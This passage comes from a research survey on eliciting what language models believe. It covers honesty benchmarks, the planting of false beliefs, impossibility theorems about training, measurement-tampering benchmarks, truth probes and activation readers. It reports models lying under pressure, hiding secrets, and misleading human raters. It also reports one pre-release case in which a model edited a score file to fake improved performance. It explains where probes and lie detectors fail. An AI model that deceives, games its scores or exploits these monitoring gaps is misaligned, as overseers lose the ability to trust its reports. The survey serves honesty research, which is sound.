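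The flaw is probably small for MASK's items, which concern facts that people can check. A model has no obvious reason to misreport whether a zoo has mammoths, for example. The flaw matters much more for the questions ELK is about, because training may have rewarded the wrong answer to the neutral question as well. A developer who trained directly on the MASK score could make things worse, because the model could improve its score either by telling the truth under pressure or by repeating the same falsehood without pressure.

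About 27% of MASK's items avoid the flaw because the tester supplies the belief. The prompt privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to mislead the user about it. MASK then skips the neutral questions and assumes that the model believes this fact. This is reasonable for facts about an invented company, which nothing in the model's training contradicts. For other facts, stating them in the prompt may not be enough to make the model believe them.

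### Training a false belief into a model

To test what it takes for a language model to believe something, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after the model's training data ended. Others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

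They compared three methods. The first put the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second edited the weights that seemed to store the original fact. The third fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues then looked for signs of belief beyond repeating the claim. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the errors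 in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

Editing the weights worked badly. Chalmers describes a similar weakness in earlier work, in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

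The prompted models used the false fact in their tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The models trained on documents generally kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims, and often tried to convince their opponent. More time to think made little difference. In a separate test with six facts and another model, Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the belief.

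These results show why using a claim is not enough to establish belief in it. A prompted model uses the claim when it sets the oven to 450°F, but gives it up when challenged. Some cases were mixed even after training on documents. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Chalmers's "in-between believing" seems to describe this better than either belief or disbelief.

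Ordinary truth probes did not distinguish false facts given in a prompt from false facts trained into the model. In both cases, they mostly classified the false facts as true and the original facts as false, except for the most absurd claims. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 20 false and 20 true facts into it, and also used 20 facts it had learned in the ordinary way. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false facts, but failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

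Catching a false fact in this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

A well-planted belief is useful for testing honesty because researchers know what the model believes without having to ask it. If a model firmly believes that cakes bake at 450°F, its honest answer is "450". However, planting beliefs worked best for plausible, isolated facts, and it is a less useful guide to beliefs that a model forms by itself about things no person understands. A model could also pass the behavioural tests without holding the planted belief if it hid its disbelief in every task and argument.

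### The network and the character

A model that follows a prompt to recommend baking at 450°F, but drops the recommendation when someone challenges it, behaves rather like an actor. A language model can write as a physicist in one conversation and as a fraudster in the next. Fine-tuning gives it a default character, the helpful assistant, which a prompt can replace with another. The question "What does the model believe?" may therefore be about the information in the network, which any character could draw on, or about what the current character takes to be true.

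MASK's neutral questions come with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", while the pressure prompt may make the model speak for someone else, such as a company with something to hide. A contradiction between the answers could then mean either that the assistant lied or that the network was playing a character who lies. Ren and colleagues tried to check this with GPT-4o. After each reply under pressure, they sent a follow-up message meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its persona, and asked about what it had just said. When they excluded evasive replies, the model's admissions and denials of lying agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases.

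This shows that the assistant usually disowns the statements that MASK counts as lies. It is weaker evidence about what was happening in the model when it made them. A model rereading the conversation can identify a false statement as any well-informed reader could, without access to why it was made. Whether the assistant or a character lied makes no difference to someone misled by a false press statement.

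ELK is concerned with the network's belief rather than the assistant character's. If fine-tuning produced a character who saw the vault as a human viewer would, the fake screen would fool the character. It would sincerely say that the diamond is in the room, even though the network uses information about the theft to predict the video. The character would therefore be a human simulator despite being perfectly sincere.

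Slocum and colleagues' results suggest one way to separate the two, since beliefs from a prompt were much easier to dislodge than beliefs from training. This fits Chalmers's distinction between stored beliefs and active judgments, because a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. But probes also read activations, and ordinary truth probes classified the prompted falsehoods as true. These probes may detect what is true from the current character's point of view, or in the story the prompt sets up.

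A test for the network's belief should therefore vary the character the model plays as well as the wording of the question. A researcher could ask about the diamond while the model speaks as the assistant, as a security guard and as the robber, and have it predict the rest of the video each time. If the answers differ but the predictions are equally good, the difference probably comes from the characters rather than from what the network has worked out about the vault.

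## Can rewarding answers people can check produce honest answers to those they cannot?

Developers can't reliably read a model's beliefs, but they can reward true answers when people can check them. On those questions, a model earns the most reward by giving its best guess, which is the honest answer. Developers hope it will keep doing so on questions nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about why nothing guarantees this, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens anyway.

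### Two goals that earn the same reward

The theorems are about training strategies, which consist of a scoring rule, a procedure for collecting training data, and a learning algorithm that turns an initial system and the data into a trained system. The scoring rule can depend only on things the developers observe. In the simplest case, an evaluator (a person or a program) makes a best guess at the right answer, and the system earns 1 point for matching that guess and 0 otherwise.

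A system is robustly capable in a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected score in each of them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather AI that answers questions using readings from one station, whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If the developers check answers against another station, a robustly capable system estimates the wind from the other readings and what it knows about the weather, instead of repeating "no wind". The definition concerns only the score, so a robustly capable system can still be dishonest.

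A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both goals in every training situation. Suppose one goal is to give the true answer and the other is to give the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator is right throughout training, both goals reward the same answers. Adding more examples where the evaluator is right doesn't remove the ambiguity, because those examples also fit both goals.

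The impossibility theorem follows in four steps:

1. Imagine a system that aims to match the evaluator and does this as well as possible everywhere.
2. During training the evaluator is always right, so this system's answers are also the best ones for the goal of telling the truth. It therefore counts as robustly capable.
3. Suppose the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Then it could produce this one.
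4. In some situation outside training, the evaluator gets the answer wrong. There, the system gives the evaluator's wrong answer even though its own best guess is different.

This system is the human simulator. The theorem shows that training may produce it even when every training label is correct. An equally capable honest system also gives the best answers during training, so the strategy could produce it instead.

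### The code checker in numbers

In the earlier example, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 snippets, all correctly. An honest reporter that recognises every fault would score 1,000, and so would a simulator that predicts the engineer's verdicts. If the developers then deploy the model on 100 harder snippets, 40 of which fool the engineer, the honest reporter would judge all 100 correctly but the simulator only 60.

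The developers may not notice, because the engineer also marks the harder snippets. The engineer gives the simulator 100 out of 100 and the honest reporter 60.

| Snippets | Marked against | Honest reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in training, all labels correct | Engineer's labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 in training, 20 learnable errors | Engineer's labels | 980 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 in training, 20 random errors | Engineer's labels | 980 | 980 |
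| 100 harder ones, 40 fool the engineer | The truth | 100 | 60 |
| 100 harder ones, 40 fool the engineer | Engineer's verdicts | 60 | 100 |

The second row illustrates the stronger theorem. Suppose the engineer always approves functions that crash on an empty list, and 20 of the 1,000 training snippets have this fault. These errors are learnable by Friedl and colleagues' definition, which means that the label the system should expect, given everything it observes, differs from the answer it should consider most likely to be true. The simulator learns to reproduce the engineer's mistakes and scores 1,000. The honest reporter labels the 20 functions faulty and scores 980, so it isn't robustly capable. Under the theorem, every robustly capable system is dishonest when training contains learnable errors. The theorem needs roughly the same conditions on the environment as the earlier result about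 when honest answers are true.

Random errors do less harm. If the engineer mislabels 20 snippets through unpredictable slips of attention, the best prediction of the label is still the correct verdict, so the simulator has no advantage.

The stronger theorem guarantees dishonest answers only where the labels are predictably wrong. A model could learn to approve functions that crash on an empty list and report its own judgment on everything else. It would score 1,000 in training and might still get the 100 harder snippets right. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a model that answers dishonestly in training will also do so on harder questions.

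Experiments with imperfect rewards fit the theorem fairly well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained on an imperfect reward with models trained on an always-correct one, in question answering and programming. Human approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers both rose much more with the imperfect reward. With the correct reward, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, and people marked them "unsure". The experiment measured correctness and approval, so it doesn't establish that the models believed something other than what they said.

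But real models do not always learn their evaluators' errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes work by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' errors without seeing the right answers, but copied others. A model that corrects errors in its training labels gets less than the maximum training score, so the theorem does not apply to it.

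### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility theorem shows that training may fail, but not how likely failure is. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues describe it in their abstract as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, but the formal theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable systems. A strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent, because the learning algorithm may tend towards one goal even when the feedback fits both equally well.

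*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that networks fit simpler patterns earlier in training. This would favour honesty if saying what is true were simpler for the network than saying what the engineer would conclude, which requires a model of the engineer. But language models are trained extensively to predict what people would write, so predicting the engineer's conclusion might be simpler. Developers who relied on a tendency towards honesty would have to establish it by experiment, and even then it might not guarantee honest answers.

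Feedback could depend on the model's activations as well as its answers. An honest reporter and a simulator that give identical answers in training may compute them differently, and a scoring rule that could detect the difference would give them different scores. Friedl and colleagues leave this kind of feedback to future work.

Developers can also make more questions checkable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a better testing tool might expose the faults in some of the 40 snippets that the engineer misjudges. Making more questions checkable reduces the number on which the two reporters differ, but the theorem still applies as long as the evaluator is wrong about something outside the training data.

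### From easy questions to hard ones

Training on easy questions can work nearly as well as training on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly with Llama 2 70B, an open language model. They used four sets of questions, from primary-school science to college mathematics and computer science, and sorted them by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They gave the model easy examples, hard examples or none, and tested it on hard questions. They used the examples in the prompt, for fine-tuning or to train a probe.

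Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training recovers:

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

If a model answers 50% of college questions correctly without training, 60% after training on college questions and 58% after training on high-school questions, then training on the easier questions produces 80% of the improvement that training on the harder ones does. Hase and colleagues usually found between 70% and 100%. They suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is.

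Later work found much weaker transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how well thousands of language models had done on each question. They used a method from educational testing in which the probability that a model answers correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)), where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Improvements shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups widened, and with large gaps the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than the original.

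The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between what is hard for models and most measures of what is hard for people. ELK concerns questions that are hard for people but that the model can answer. If most models get a question wrong, the model may not know the answer, so its failure is not evidence of dishonesty. Hase and colleagues' measures of human difficulty are therefore closer to the problem, although they also noted that performance might decline when the gap was large enough.

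The form of the task may matter as well. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a model that wrote out solutions did worse both when it moved from easy to hard problems and from hard to easy ones. According to Kordi and colleagues, the same work found that models trained to score answers could make the transition. That is somewhat encouraging for ELK, where the reporter has to judge a situation that another part of the system has already worked out.

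All of these experiments measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether the training produced an honest reporter or a simulator. An honest model that knows college physics and a model that simulates a physicist would both answer a physics question correctly. Only questions like the 40 snippets would distinguish the two models.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, came closer by testing what reward models, which learn from human feedback to score answers, had learned to reward. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets that differed in some deliberate way. By default, the reward models favoured answers that sounded like typical internet text, rather than learning to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. Training can therefore fit the labels without producing either an honest reporter or a careful simulation of the evaluator.

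Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one method, they trained a probe on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to political claims from a fact-checking site. Even when the prompt asked whether each claim was factually correct, the probe's verdicts matched the claim's political leaning better than its truth. Most of the methods they tested also lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation in a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. They scored every method against known answers, so this too is a test of accuracy. But the effect of a character's opinion is worryingly similar to what a human simulator would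 show.

### Measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built tests that contain the crucial questions. Measurement tampering means making measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. The post announcing the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, treats tampering as a special case of ELK, because an AI that tampers successfully knows something its overseer does not. The researchers' best guess was that tampering is the most important and tractable class of ELK problems.

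One of the four datasets turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault with a diamond in it, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector changes the vault's code so that it always reports full shine and a diamond, and the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, because all three measurements look fine but the diamond is gone. In a real positive, the measurements look fine and the diamond is there.

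The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake positives. The trusted programs used only 29 simple kinds of action, while the untrusted ones could also use 76 harder kinds. A method for detecting tampering could use the programs and the measurements, but not information about where the diamond was in the untrusted programs. Its score, called AUROC, was the probability that it rated a random real positive above a random fake one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

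A classifier that had learned only whether the measurements look good should rate real and fake positives similarly and score about 0.5. On another dataset, of stories about an AI with a profit target, some classifiers trained on the trusted stories, which were easy cases with correct labels, did worse than that. They scored significantly below 0.5 because they tended to rate the fakes higher. The models did contain the relevant information, because a classifier trained on the true answers was nearly perfect.

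The method that did best on the stories learned from failed tampering. If one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably gone wrong, so Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases and used it to look for signs of tampering where the measurements agreed. Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and got 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the original 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that random differences in training explain the gap. But the method needs examples of failed tampering, which it wouldn't get from an AI that always tampered successfully.

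Daniels and colleagues' own method exploits the ambiguity of the training data. They train two classifiers that both fit the trusted labels, then train the pair to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled programs where they already disagree most. The classifiers learn to extend the same labels in two different ways, ideally "the diamond is there" and "the measurements look good". Telling them apart afterwards doesn't require any labelled fake positives. In these datasets the measurements almost always look good when the diamond is there, so where the two disagree, the classifier that outputs "no" should be the one tracking the diamond.

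On the diamonds, this came within 0.01 of the best method without using the untrusted measurements. It works because the developers add assumptions that the labels don't contain. They assume that the two classifiers should disagree on at least 10% of the unlabelled cases, which is close to the actual rate of fake positives, and that tampering only hides bad outcomes. Adding such assumptions is one way to keep a training strategy from being indifferent. If the assumptions are wrong, the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

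Roger and colleagues' methods did worst on the dataset closest to the code-checking example, where the measurements were test results and a fake positive was a faulty function that passed all its tests. None of the methods came near the performance of a classifier trained on the true answers. The models were also poor at predicting the test results, so they may not have contained the information an honest reporter would need to identify the faulty functions.

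These scores still measure accuracy, since they compare a classifier's rating with the actual state of the vault. They are better evidence about honesty than an ordinary exam score, because the measurements are wrong in the cases being scored. In the diamond experiment, the models also predicted the measurements well, including those that had been tampered with, which suggests that they kept track of the tampering. But the models were small, with 350 million parameters in the diamond experiment, and the researchers wrote the tampering into the data, so no AI had chosen to tamper or had any reason to hide it.

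### Telling the model who is marking

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way to train models despite evaluators' mistakes. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model will receive. In deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. The model should then behave as that evaluator would want.

The first experiment was about political bias. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on texts that each took one of four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and carried a label naming that position. They tested it with the label "unbiased", a label not used in training. For comparison, a second model was trained on the same texts without labels, and a third with the labels shuffled. In each test, the model was asked to write two texts on a topic from opposite political perspectives, and another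 language model judged whether it had treated both even-handedly.

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Not trained on the biased texts | 82.0% |

The correct labels undid a little under half of the damage that the biased texts had caused. The judge belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, so it may have favoured them, and the paper treats the result as evidence only of the effect's direction. The experiment also measured only bias and did not compare what the model said with what it believed.

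The second experiment is closer to ELK. A user answered a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether the answer was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* represented how easily the evaluator could be fooled. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label gave its value. In the test, the label described an evaluator who could not be fooled.

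With correct labels, the rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without labels, and accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and remained as sycophantic as before in the other three. Again the experiment measured accuracy and did not test what the model believed. A model of this size can presumably add single digits, so agreeing with a wrong sum was probably dishonest.

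The reward also encouraged correcting the user more than it seems to. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user got a higher reward than agreeing, and the model could tell from the label when this was so. If the values of *s* were evenly spread, half of the training rewarded the right behaviour. A model without labels would have averaged 1 point whether it corrected the user or agreed, which may be why it ended up about where it started. To write the labels, the researchers also had to know how unreliable each evaluator was. The engineer who approves functions that crash on an empty list doesn't know about that blind spot, and so can't describe it.

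In the vault example, the label might describe an evaluator that no fake screen could fool. The model would still be predicting an evaluator's verdict, and its answer would match its own best guess if it assumed this evaluator knew everything it did. But the model might instead take the label to mean an unusually careful human, who would check the screen for rips and find none. Both readings fit every scene that people can label, so the impossibility theorem applies to the label too.

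## Can a reading of the model's activations serve as the standard?

Even after telling a model who is grading its answers, developers still have to judge it by those answers. They could instead read the model's belief from its activations and compare its answer with that. If the reading indicates that the vault's AI believes the diamond is gone, but the AI answers that it is in the room, developers can call the answer dishonest without knowing where the diamond is. This works only if the reading tracks what the model believes, including on questions people can't check.

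### Searching for consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find such a reading without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It has four steps:

1. Write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
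2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Train a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the text is true, by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible.

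For each question, the loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Here p(yes) is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text, and p(no) the probability it gives to the "No" text. The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises a lack of confidence, since one of the two should be close to 0.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
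|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe could get a perfect score by always giving 0.5 if the loss had no confidence term, or by always giving 0 if it had no consistency term. The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires some knowledge of the right answers. They also sketched a way to choose the assignment without labels, using statements joined by "and".

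Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. In a test that bears more directly on honesty, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered examples before each question to push the models towards wrong answers. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to its activations stayed at about 83%. The bad examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

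### Other things that are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish knowledge from other features. Suppose h is 1 if a question has some yes-or-no feature, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. For a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, whatever the feature is.

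The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe. That depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of them instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

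When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt included no opinion from Alice on the text, only an explanation that she answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, the output of almost half of the CCS probes then matched her wrong answer. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

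A probe that tracks Alice's opinion is close to a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be coherent too. They admit that their result with Alice's opinion may have a more mundane explanation, which is that the probe only detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched an earlier one.

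The failures of truth probes on negated sentences suggest that training on correct answers doesn't remove the problem. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reported accuracy of only 37–41% on negated scientific facts when the training data contained few negations. At below 50%, the probes would have been more accurate with their answers reversed, so they may have been partly ignoring the word "not". According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

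Later work has not produced a dependable replacement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts and then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several methods, and pairing unsupervised methods with training on easy questions. These combinations sometimes did better than earlier methods, but nothing they tested did reliably well on all three of their challenges.

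### Models that make mistakes for Bob

To score a reading, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers even though it has the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, and make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition set, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it calls "21 + 34 = 65" true and "21 + 34 = 55" false.

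The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. In Alice's prompts, "this statement is true" and "the model will call this statement true" always agree, so a probe could learn either. In Bob's prompts, the two can differ. The researchers measured how much of the gap in AUROC between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered, much as Hase and colleagues did with their own measure. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with a score of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

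The models therefore kept usable information about the truth while giving Bob's answers. This information was easiest to read in the middle layers, and probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output rather than the truth. CCS recovered 54% of the gap from easy to hard questions when trained on Alice's easy prompts, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled data.

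The vault is a harder case because a viewer's conclusions are always right in its training scenes, so a probe that learned to predict them would do well in training. With the quirky models, a probe that learned Bob's rule would do badly, because the rule gives wrong answers to many of Alice's questions. The quirky models show that a probe can learn something other than "what the model will say", but not that it would learn where the diamond is rather than what a viewer would conclude.

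The name also gives the model a simple cue for when to change its answer. The model might work out the true answer as usual and change it only at the end, when Bob is in the prompt. A model that has learned to please its evaluators over long training might have no such separate step. Even the fine-tuning method made some difference. The best probe recovered 76% of the gap from easy to hard questions when Mallen and colleagues trained a small add-on, but 69% when they updated all the weights.

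*Did you lie?* tested models that hide something without needing a name to trigger it. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 of these models, including some that believe the user is a woman. When asked to translate the user's words into French, a model with this belief uses feminine forms. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its private reasoning that it does, but tells the user that it doesn't.

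The researchers tried several lie detectors, which detect signs of lying rather than whether a statement is true. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies the prompt asked for | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
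| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probes did better at ranking answers than at classifying them. Both had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so part of the loss probably came from a badly placed cut-off. The probe on "Did you lie?" scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, made the model keep the secret about gender, so its decline probably came from the fine-tuning and not from the kind of lie. The trained models learned from transcripts generated by prompting, so lies that arise in other ways could be easier or harder to detect.

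Even a perfect truth probe would miss a true but misleading answer like Mary's about Valentino. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some can reliably deceive with statements that aren't false.

### Readers that answer in words

A probe gives a reading for one property at a time. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a reader that takes any question. An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model with extra training to accept recorded activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a row of placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?" At each placeholder, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

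h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars denote a vector's length, so the recorded activation is rescaled to the length of the oracle's own activation. The oracle then answers the question in words.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. In each, it answered a question about the instructions a chatbot had received, answered a yes-or-no question about a text, or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations.

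Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models with secrets, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

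Their mistakes are also hard to recognise. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when their confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public versions often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when asked for them.

Text inversion could also explain many of the apparent successes. An oracle that has learned to predict nearby tokens can reconstruct the text behind an activation and then answer as any reader of that text would, and it may also use its own general knowledge. In the vault, an oracle might reconstruct a video of a diamond on its pedestal and answer that the diamond is there. It would then be a human simulator, even though it had access to the activations.

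One test rules out text inversion as a way to get the answer. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then recorded activations while the models read only "My name is" and a person's name. The oracle had to say, for example, what that person's favourite food was. It was right about 14% of the time on open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was right 35% of the time. The oracle therefore recovered some information that wasn't in the text. However, the fine-tuned open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so asking worked far better than reading their activations when they had no reason to hide the answer.

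*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training conversations, using activations from several layers at once, and strengthening the signal at the placeholders. According to the paper, the largest improvements will probably come from a better training task than predicting nearby text.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, a reader that doesn't learn from questions and answers. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

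At each position in a text, the model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, it multiplies the list by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token it could output next. Slightly changing the numbers at a middle layer changes the final numbers at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each final number changes with each middle-layer number.

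In a single text, the Jacobian mixes two things: the activation's general tendency to make the model say a word, and what the model happens to be doing with it there. The researchers average over many positions in 1,000 texts to isolate the general tendency. For layer ℓ, this gives

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same or a later position t′. To read an activation h, they calculate

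W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. This produces a score for every token, and the tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a pre-release test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the file of scores instead. As the model typed the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared in the lens.

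Anthropic takes this as a sign of what the model intended. It is a useful warning, since the model hadn't written the word. But an attentive reader of the transcript would also think of "manipulation", and the lens alone doesn't show whether the word reflects a plan or a description of what is happening.

A few of these word patterns, usually 25 or fewer, can reproduce part of an activation, and the researchers call that part the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether the model's reports depend on the J-space, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced its representation of one item with that of another.

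They did this separately for the part of each representation inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and for the rest. They scaled both changes to the same size. Changing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Changing the rest did so in 5% of trials, and in none when they also kept the J-space fixed.

They compare the J-space to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. They say the lens captures this structure only approximately and incompletely. It finds only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The reportable part of the model's processing may therefore be larger than the J-space.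 Variance also measures size, and a small signal can greatly affect what the model does.

### Knowledge that a sincere report leaves out

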